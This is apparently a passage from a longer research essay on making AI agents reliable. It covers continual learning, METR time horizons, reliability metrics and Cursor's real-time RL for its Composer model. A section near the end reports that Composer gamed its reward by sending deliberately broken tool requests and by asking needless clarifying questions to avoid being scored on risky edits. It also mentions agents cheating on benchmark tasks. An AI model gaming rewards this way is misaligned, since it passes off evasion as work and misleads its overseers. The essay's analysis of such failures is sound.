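These methods deal with delay more directly than a larger memory does, because a later result can change how the model behaves at an earlier step. They also pose a problem for the strong case for commercial use, because all of the weight training can take place on simulated tasks before release, as defenders of scale propose. But it is uncertain whether a model that learns to take good notes over a short sequence of invented tasks will do the same over six months at a real company.

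### Changing only a few weights

Some lessons are hard to put into a note, as Patel's saxophone example suggests, so researchers have looked for ways to update weights with less forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a model with an unusual architecture, in which some layers work like a very large table and each input reads only a few rows. When new facts arrive, training changes only the rows that score highest on a formula borrowed from search engines. The formula favours rows that the new text uses heavily and other text seldom uses. Inputs that read other rows are largely unaffected.

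The researchers compared sparse memory finetuning with full finetuning, which can change every weight, and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On factual questions, sparse memory finetuning caused less forgetting than either for a given amount of learning.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, built their own version of sparse memory finetuning on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. Training raised the model's score on multiple-choice medical exam questions by 2.5 percentage points. To check for forgetting, they tested how well the model answered trivia questions and predicted ordinary text. Both results stayed within about one point of the original model's. LoRA and full finetuning raised the exam score more but clearly worsened both other results.

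Smaller updates do less damage, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right rows. A fairer comparison would stop each method at the same exam score and then measure what the model had forgotten. The 2025 result is more convincing here because it concerns the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Developers wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch to use the method. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models, which then learned new facts quickly and forgot little. Full finetuning taught the models less and sharply lowered their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

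All of this work tests facts or exam questions. The 2025 paper acknowledges that an agent can already look up facts in documents, and the accounts agent doesn't need new weights to remember a bill for $14,000. It needs to become better at estimating, which none of these experiments measured. A model with half a billion weights is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the largest models, and the amount of forgetting could be quite different in those.

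Experiments with RL come closer to testing skills. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that trained in five simulated environments one after another ended up about as good as agents that had trained in all five together, and largely kept their earlier skills. Forgetting was more noticeable in ALFWorld, a household simulation, and in SearchQA, a question-answering task. Practice on other tasks had also helped least with these two. In the runs with just two environments, the researchers used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights.

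If this holds for larger models, a developer could add a new kind of bookkeeping without repeating all the earlier training. But the agents could practise in each environment as often as necessary, and a system that updated itself every week would go through far more than five rounds in a year.

### Updates in the middle of a task

*No Time Like the Present* (2026) goes further and changes weights while the agent is still working. The method adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model. As the agent works, the method trains the adapter on text recording the agent's actions and their results, and the updated adapter influences the agent's later decisions.

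An agent that is stuck keeps producing the same text, and training on that text could make it even more likely to repeat itself. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a model's context led to more errors, and training could also put those errors into the weights. The researchers running this experiment therefore gave repeated text less influence on the updates.

On ALFWorld and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming problems, the method did better than both an adapter trained once before the task began and continuous training without the filter. Most of the gain came from tasks where the model had a fair chance of succeeding but tended to go off track.

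The experiment tests sustained attention, the first thing the accounts agent needs, more than learning from late results. The agent trains on the text of its own work, not on a grade for the outcome, so May's bill would only add more text, and nothing would mark February's estimate as the decision to change. The tests also cover only learning within a task, so they don't show whether a useful update would survive months of later updates.

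### Working without a reset

Most tests give the agent a clean start for every task, but a company can't reset its books between tasks. In *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), Romain Froger and colleagues studied agents that don't get a clean start. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they turned tasks from GAIA2, a test of general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, into long sequences. The agent's conversation, memory and files carried over from one task to the next, as did the effects of its earlier actions. Agents that scored well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as context, files and earlier errors accumulated.

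Froger and colleagues then trained agents with RL on sequences of tasks instead of isolated tasks, so that the agents could learn how early actions limit later ones. This made them more reliable in continuous work. The improvement also transferred to other kinds of tasks without further training.

Voss gives no figures for the drop, the improvement or the transfer, and doesn't mention the size of the models. The paper is still under review, and for now it suggests that sequential training helps but doesn't show how much. If the result holds up, it will favour simulated practice over learning from use, since a developer can string tasks together before release.

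*CRONOS* (2026) tested how much continuous training helps simulated robots. Two robot-control models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, had to perform four tasks in a row without stopping. Some versions had trained in separate episodes, and others had trained continuously from one task to the next. Both kinds did about equally well on the first task. On the second, in sequences they had met in training, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time with continuous training and 26% with separate episodes. For SpatialVLA, the rates were 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, continuous training nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's, compared with training in separate episodes. The pattern was similar in unfamiliar sequences.

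A test with one task would have missed this difference. The robots had learned to cope with the situation their previous task left behind, such as an object in an unusual place. An accounts agent needs a comparable skill when it finds April's errors in May's ledger, but it could cope with these errors without learning why they happened.

*LongDS-Bench* reset the agent's working environment once during long data analyses and compared its accuracy on the remaining requests with that of a run without a reset. Accuracy was higher with the reset on tasks where the uninterrupted run had gone badly, and lower where it had gone well. Some of this pattern would appear even if resets did nothing, because the tasks were grouped by the results of the uninterrupted run, and a task that goes unusually badly once tends to go better the next time.

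Agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. They explored and checked less, and relied more on what they had already built. Experienced people also save effort this way, but it is dangerous if the earlier work contains an error, such as a wrong total for January.

RL researchers have worked for longer on environments without resets, though not mainly with language models. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, finds gaps in what their tests show. One test lets the system practice independently for long periods, but an outside intervention still returns it to its starting conditions. Others require a simulated walker to keep adjusting to a new target speed, but don't separately measure whether it remembers how to move at the old one. Some of the results in the review mainly show that the problem is hard, and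 don't demonstrate that any system has a lasting memory or can trace a result to a distant cause.

### Months of simulated history

*Claw-Anything* (2026) tests personal assistants on a long history of user activity that they played no part in. A language model invents a user and fills in more than three months of events across email, calendars and other services, one event at a time. Many of the events are irrelevant, and some contradict each other. The 200 test tasks come with an average of about 192,000 words of records each, and each task requires about ten services.

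GPT-5.5 did best, getting 34.5% of tasks right on a single attempt but only 20.0% right on all three attempts. Scores fell as the researchers lengthened the history and as they added more irrelevant events. Agents usually found the information they needed but then failed to act on it correctly. They scored 6.7% when they had to notice a need without being asked, compared with 25.9% on ordinary requests. The accounts agent faces such a need when it comes across January's unexplained payment.

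Agents do need the history, however. On tasks that depended on it, the success rate was 21.0% with the records and zero without them.

The researchers also generated 2,000 practice tasks with different invented users. They collected 1,500 successful runs and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on them. The table compares the fine-tuned model with some of the other models tested.

| Model | Weights | Right on a single attempt | Right on all three attempts |
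|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after fine-tuning | 27 billion | 33.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.1 trillion | 22.8% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 31.7% | 17.0% |

Relevant practice made a model with 27 billion weights roughly as good as one with 754 billion, and better than one with over a trillion. This counts against the claim that size alone produces reliability. Every user was invented, so the result doesn't show that agents need real customers. The same program produced the practice and the test, so part of the gain may also come from familiarity with how it writes tasks. Qwen3.6-27B, the next version of the model, achieved more than half of the improvement on single attempts without this practice, so more general advances in training can evidently produce much of the same gain.

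The test also does not show that an agent can learn from the delayed outcomes of its own decisions. The agent receives three months of finished records and has one task to do. None of the events in the records resulted from its own decisions, so it never has to recognise that something it did in the first month caused trouble in the third.

### What a test at release misses

Developers mostly test a model before release and assume that customers will get the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this assumption fails once a system learns from experience. They write z for the system's internal state, which includes its notes and weights, and describe its response to an input x as a draw from the distribution

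p(output | z, x)

In a frozen system z never changes, so the same request has the same range of likely answers for every user on every day. In a system that learns, z depends on everything that has happened since release. Two companies could start with identical accounts agents in January and have agents with different habits by June. The agents' own actions would widen the gap, because an agent that questions more invoices receives more explanations to learn from.

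A developer could in principle test each copy after every change. With 16,000 client companies and monthly updates, that would mean 192,000 rounds of testing a year, and some systems would change after every session. Monitors can also become outdated because developers tune them to the behaviour of the released model. They may then raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss new kinds of failure.

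Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a system through many invented histories before release to see which behaviours it can develop, including under attack. After release, developers would try to forecast how each copy will change. The proposal is largely untested, and they warn that forecasting may face the same obstacles here as with other complex systems that change over time. They suggest starting with products that already have memory, where less is at stake than with systems that rewrite their own weights.

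*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which twenty models each work through 352 tasks twice, in software environments that change 26 times along the way. In one condition, the agent keeps its notes, saved skills and a searchable record of past tasks. In the other, it has no past experience to use. Every task starts a new conversation, so an agent can carry over what it learns only through its stored memory. Comparing the two conditions can show whether experience helps and whether agents revise what they have learned when the software changes. However, each model goes through each environment only once per condition, so if learning can vary widely from the same starting point, a single run may not be typical.

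Such tests do not have to take months. SCLATE runs on a simulated clock that keeps pace with real time while the agent works and jumps ahead when the agent is idle. In one scenario, a message from an agent running Sonnet 5 schedules four replies, and the clock jumps to the time when each is due. A developer could use the same method to deliver May's bill minutes after February's estimate and check whether the agent's next estimate improves.

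## Trends across released models

Unlike an experiment that changes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, a new release usually changes the model's size, training data and RL, and often the harness as well. Comparing it with the previous model therefore reveals little about which change mattered. But such comparisons cover several years and include the largest models, which few outside researchers could afford to train. The best-known series of such comparisons is METR's record of time horizons.

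### How METR estimates a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays skilled professionals to do its tasks as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score the results. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. This average multiplies the times instead of adding them, so one very slow person affects it less. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

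Each agent then gets six attempts at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent earned its score by cheating, and check that it had enough tokens to finish. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which declines from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T is ten hours and b is 1, the agent completes about 91% of one-hour tasks, half of ten-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks.

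A horizon of ten hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The half-year accounts would count as one long task only because June's books depend on January's.

The people METR times also lack the background an employee would have. A bookkeeper who already knows the company needs less time than a newly hired contractor, so METR's task lengths probably overstate how long the same work takes an employee.

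### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's 50% horizon has grown from minutes to at least two working days in three years.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
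| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026, when METR introduced a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that limits the shape of the fitted curve. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the figure for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 4 hours 16 minutes.

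From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. Growth has sped up. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This explanation fits the moderate case for scale, but it is an interpretation of the agents' behaviour and doesn't identify which part of training produced that behaviour.

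The individual horizons are much less certain than they appear in the table. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set, an increase of more than half for the same model. The original confidence intervals were wide enough that, according to METR, the new estimates generally fell within them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

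The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because an error that affects every task by the same factor cancels out. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon in the table would be double its correct value, but the ratio between any two would still be right. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler's main worry is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make their times, and therefore the newest models' horizons, too short.

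The difficulty of a task for an AI also doesn't rise at a constant rate with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the early growth in horizons took less improvement than the later growth.

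By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. It needs many tasks that an agent fails to find the task length at which the agent fails half the time, and Mythos Preview was completing too many of the longest ones. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks. It now warns that measurements with these tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower limit.

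On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new measurements on a set of much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is even less certain than the earlier figures.

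A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* found the same rate in METR's data at the start of 2026, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a large share of developers' compute. The reasoning resembles Ord's point that RL could grow without adding much to total compute only while it was a small part of the total. The November figures show no slowdown. The prediction could be early, since developers may still have room to expand RL or may have found more efficient ways to use it.

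### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio between the two is at most 0.19. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as four hours, which raises the upper limit to 0.25. Both limits are below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies in Ord's half-life model.

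In METR's formula, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, T, depends only on the slope b. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives (t/T)^b = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is T/4^(1/b). The half-life model's ratio of 0.32 needs a b of about 1.2, and a ratio of 0.19 needs about 0.83. At the lower value, success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer, so the agent fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than the half-life model predicts.

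A mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce a low ratio, because it can make the failure rate seem to fall even when the rate is constant within each group. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard for it and have a half-life of 2 hours, while the rest are easy and have a half-life of 64 hours. At 1.4 hours, the agent completes 62% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones, an average of 80%. At 7.4 hours, it completes 8% and 92%, an average of 50%. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.19, as low as Mythos Preview's.

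METR's data for GPT-5 look like a mixture of tasks the model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, but on about two-thirds of the tasks a second attempt would have had the same result as the first.

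A low 80% horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is inconsistent. It may match invoices reliably but be very bad at estimating contractors' bills, in which case the company could use it only for the invoices. To do this, the company has to know in advance which jobs the agent does reliably. Otherwise, one in five sets of accounts will be unusable, and the company will have to identify which ones.

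The ratio also seems to have changed little between models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. In the seven months between GPT-5's release and METR's test of Mythos Preview, training improvements apparently lengthened the tasks agents could do at both success rates without making agents proportionally more dependable. METR also finds similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates.

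METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. With a b of 0.83, the formula would give Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but measuring it properly would take a large number of very short tasks. Mistakes in the tasks would also matter far more, because one impossible task in a set of a hundred would limit a perfect agent to a 99% success rate.

### A larger training run and a better agent

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that answered without reasoning first. Six months later it released GPT-5, which could reason at length before answering. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the stronger agent. Training computing power and reasoning ability usually increase together, so this pair is close to a natural experiment for separating their effects.

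METR's published log of additions to its series doesn't list GPT-4.5, so the series offers no comparison between it and GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon was the longest METR had measured at the time, exceeding the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, held by xAI's Grok 4.

If larger pretraining alone made agents reliable, GPT-4.5 should have had the advantage. Epoch AI's judgement covers all of training, and RL probably makes up a larger share of training for reasoning models than for other models, so the gap in pretraining may have been larger than the gap in total training. The comparison is good evidence that improvements in RL, data and training methods can outweigh a larger pretraining run.

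This comparison doesn't show that pretraining had stopped mattering. GPT-5 also started from a large pretrained model, and OpenAI might have built a better agent by applying the same later training to a model the size of GPT-4.5. Comparing two models also can't show how much each of the other factors contributed, because OpenAI had six more months to find better data and more efficient methods as well as to extend RL.

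Supporters of commercial use can't cite the result as evidence that models improve by learning from use. OpenAI trained GPT-5 before releasing it, and its weights didn't change while customers used it. The company may have trained it on records of earlier conversations, but it could have done the same for GPT-4.5, and outsiders don't know how much either model gained from them. Customer demand for better coding agents may well have influenced what OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do, but this demand channel would be compatible with any explanation of how the training worked.

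Repeating the comparison with models from 2026 would require estimates of their training compute, and the leading developers no longer publish enough information to make good ones. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, but total compute also depends on how long the chips ran and how fully the software used them. It could differ several-fold between two runs on the same number of chips.

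METR has come closer to repeating the comparison by having four of its researchers spend 11 weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found Anthropic's scores on a general index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

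The finding concerns a change in the pace of progress. Much of that progress could still have come from training compute growing at its old rate, so the finding does little to weaken the case for scale. It does suggest that developers can improve models faster without a matching increase in compute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. The acceleration also isn't obvious from released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that those models could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and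 Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Developers may release more information about pretraining. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. With such figures for several models, researchers could compare agents with equally good pretraining and see how much their reliability still differed.

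### Accuracy and consistency

Time horizons combine ability with consistency. A Princeton University group that includes Stephan Rabanser and Sayash Kapoor tries to separate the two in its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The tracker covers 15 agents and two benchmarks, GAIA and the customer-service test τ-bench, and has twelve metrics in four categories.

Four of the twelve metrics measure consistency, or whether repeated runs of one task produce the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and a similar use of computing power. Three measure predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Three measure robustness to technical faults, changes in the environment and rewording of the instructions. The remaining two measure safety, by how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results.

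The Princeton group concludes that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on structured tasks and barely visible on open-ended ones. The latest update added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, all clearly more accurate than their predecessors. Reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

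The dashboard's own figures seem less discouraging. The overall score matches the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety. Four of the 15 agents illustrate how these three components relate to accuracy.

| Agent | Accuracy | Same outcome across runs | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
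| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Middling | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable on this measure. The reliability score varies less than accuracy, partly because even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. Most of the difference in reliability between that agent and the most reliable one comes from predictability.

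Consistency of outcome behaves strangely, and the reason is in its formula. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.64 if it succeeds or fails nine times in ten. The least accurate agent in the table can therefore score 0.80, well above the agent that gets half its tasks right.

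The formula also affects what the study can show about model size. The Princeton group finds that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with size, but that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. It suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more from run to run. That may be true, and it is plausible for the order of actions, but a small model could equally score high on outcome consistency by reliably failing. A better test of whether size makes agents dependable would include only tasks that both the smaller and larger models can sometimes do.

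An earlier version of the consistency formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so a task with nine successes in ten attempts counted the same as one with five. The group has corrected this. It also found that agents could get GAIA's correct answers from a file next to the task and from public websites, and it blocked access to both. Neither correction changed the group's general conclusion.

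Some other findings matter to a company with an accounts agent. The most common safety failures were financial, such as wrong charges and refunds. Agents coped well with technical faults but were often sensitive to the wording of instructions, so an agent might handle "accrue the contractor's work" correctly and mishandle "estimate what we owe the contractor". Agents had also become better at estimating their average chance of success, but not reliably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. An agent may correctly predict that about one in ten of its estimates will be wrong but fail to identify the $9,000 in February as the wrong one.

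The Princeton group concludes that scaling alone won't solve reliability and that developers need to target it specifically. It takes the noticeable improvements in calibration and safety as a sign that deliberate effort works. This counts against the "pretraining alone" view more than against the moderate form of the scaling view, since reasoning models were generally more reliable and developers can target reliability through RL before release.

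Newer models may be more consistent than the ones on the dashboard. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports. That is much higher than the 2.6% that the best model got right on all eight attempts in APEX-Accounting, though APEX-Accounting had longer tasks and stricter marking. Calculating how much Astra lost to inconsistency would also require the share of questions it got right at least once.

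### Code, computer use and judgment

AI models have improved at different speeds on different kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI capability. The three that sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where developers can use RL most easily because software can check the answers. A fourth, WeirdML V2, did not speed up, though there were too few early results to rule out a change. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, a setup that recent RL has not focused on. If larger pretraining had driven the acceleration, it would probably have been more even across the measures.

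This explanation fits computer use less well, because software can check results there too. Patel had blamed the slow progress in computer use on how hard its tasks are to repeat.

Agents were less capable at computer use than at programming. METR has found similar exponential growth in several domains, but from very different starting points. PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*, a machine-written summary of METR's work, gives horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software and reasoning, and much shorter ones for visual computer use. It also reports similar rates of improvement, which would mean that computer use was years behind in places but improving about as fast.

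The newest scores also weaken the case that progress is slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about a fifth fewer failures. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. OpenAI changed its Codex harness at the same time to speed up computer use. On another test, Mind2Web, the new model and harness together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

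These are the developer's own figures for two of its models, and 27% of tasks still ended in failure. The figures don't contradict Patel's claim that computer use lags behind coding. They cast doubt on his claim that it improves slowly, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Practice in AI-written copies of popular programs, which he had expected to help, could explain the scores, but so could better visual training or a more capable model overall.

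The widest remaining gap in performance may be between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that require judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems that its own staff could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There was some progress on the design task, where METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly models will improve at them.

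Epoch AI found a similar shortfall in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks use tasks that software can grade, and those tasks are tidier than most work. In September 2026, OpenAI published month-by-month success rates for tasks that its own researchers gave to AI between January and July. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, read the data as showing that the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, had stayed near 15 minutes while benchmark scores rose.

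OpenAI updated the data in November with a longer series and a revised method, and Google DeepMind had meanwhile published a similar chart. Naam now puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He finds that the horizon grew from June to October, but far more slowly than in METR's trend or the original AI 2027 forecast.

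Naam compares these figures with the horizons expected from the models' scores on general capability indexes. The expected horizons are 33 times as long as the actual ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. OpenAI's expected 80% horizon is nearly nine hours, compared with 16 minutes in practice.

Part of the gap comes from how one counts human time. METR's contractors are new to each task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Nine hours for a contractor could then be less than an hour for an OpenAI researcher, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the real gap is probably larger. The nine-hour figure is also an extrapolation from another index, since METR had no reliable measurements for tasks that long.

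The slow growth matters more to the dispute but is harder to interpret. Benchmark tasks stay the same from one model to the next, whereas researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they give better models harder and vaguer ones. A 15-minute task in July may therefore have been harder than one in January, so a flat trend could hide a real improvement. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to give its newer models the same tasks that the older ones attempted.

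According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, checkable ones in METR's original set. OpenAI's researchers are unusually skilled users who work alongside the people who train the models. If fixing the failures found in everyday commercial use quickly made agents reliable, OpenAI would be one of the likeliest places to see it.

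## What deployed agents show

Cursor trains its own model, Composer, on the reactions of programmers who use its coding tool, and can release the retrained model the same day. This is faster than the process at OpenAI, where researchers can tell the colleagues who train an agent when it fails and then wait for the next model. Because developers don't need to invent tasks for Composer's training from user reactions, it is the most direct case of learning from use.

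### Five hours from reaction to release

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that a simulated user would introduce errors of its own. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

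Each training cycle starts with the version of Composer that customers are using. Cursor collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it and converts their reactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

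Speed matters because the training works best on data from the version of the model being updated. With older data, an update can keep reinforcing a habit after it has stopped helping. Even fresh data is noisy, so Cursor needs a large batch to make any progress.

Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and users previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82.

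That is a small gain, but it comes from paying customers doing their own work, and an A/B test rules out many other explanations. But Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change is due to chance. The measure also misses bugs that nobody has noticed, because they stay in the codebase just as good code does.

### How Composer gamed its reward

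Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to send a deliberately broken request to a tool when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained a badly formed request, so the failure never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as failures.

The other trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions were presumably useful, since programmers often give vague instructions, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

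Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to sustain, because a programmer who wants working code will complain, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This is a fair point, but it applies only to failures that users can see. A user who gets one more polite question has little reason to complain, and the problem showed up only in combined figures for many users. An accounts agent could likewise learn to avoid being wrong by asking the manager for every doubtful estimate, which would leave the manager to guess $9,000 for the contractor's work.

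### From five hours to six months

Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If the developer of an accounts agent had to wait six months to learn whether an update had worked, they could make only two a year.

Having thousands of customers would only partly solve this. If they started in different months, some results would arrive every day, and the developer could update the model as often as Cursor does. But each result would reflect decisions made half a year earlier. At one update every five hours, those decisions would come from a version about 875 updates old, and Cursor keeps its cycle short to avoid training on old data. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged for six months, which would keep the data fresh but allow only two rounds of trial and adjustment a year.

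Cursor expects a milder version of this problem. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about a later version of the model, research lead Federico Cassano says that Cursor is shortening the cycle for now because this makes training more stable. He says Cursor will have to lengthen it again as Composer takes on longer tasks, and that credit assignment gets harder as runs get longer.

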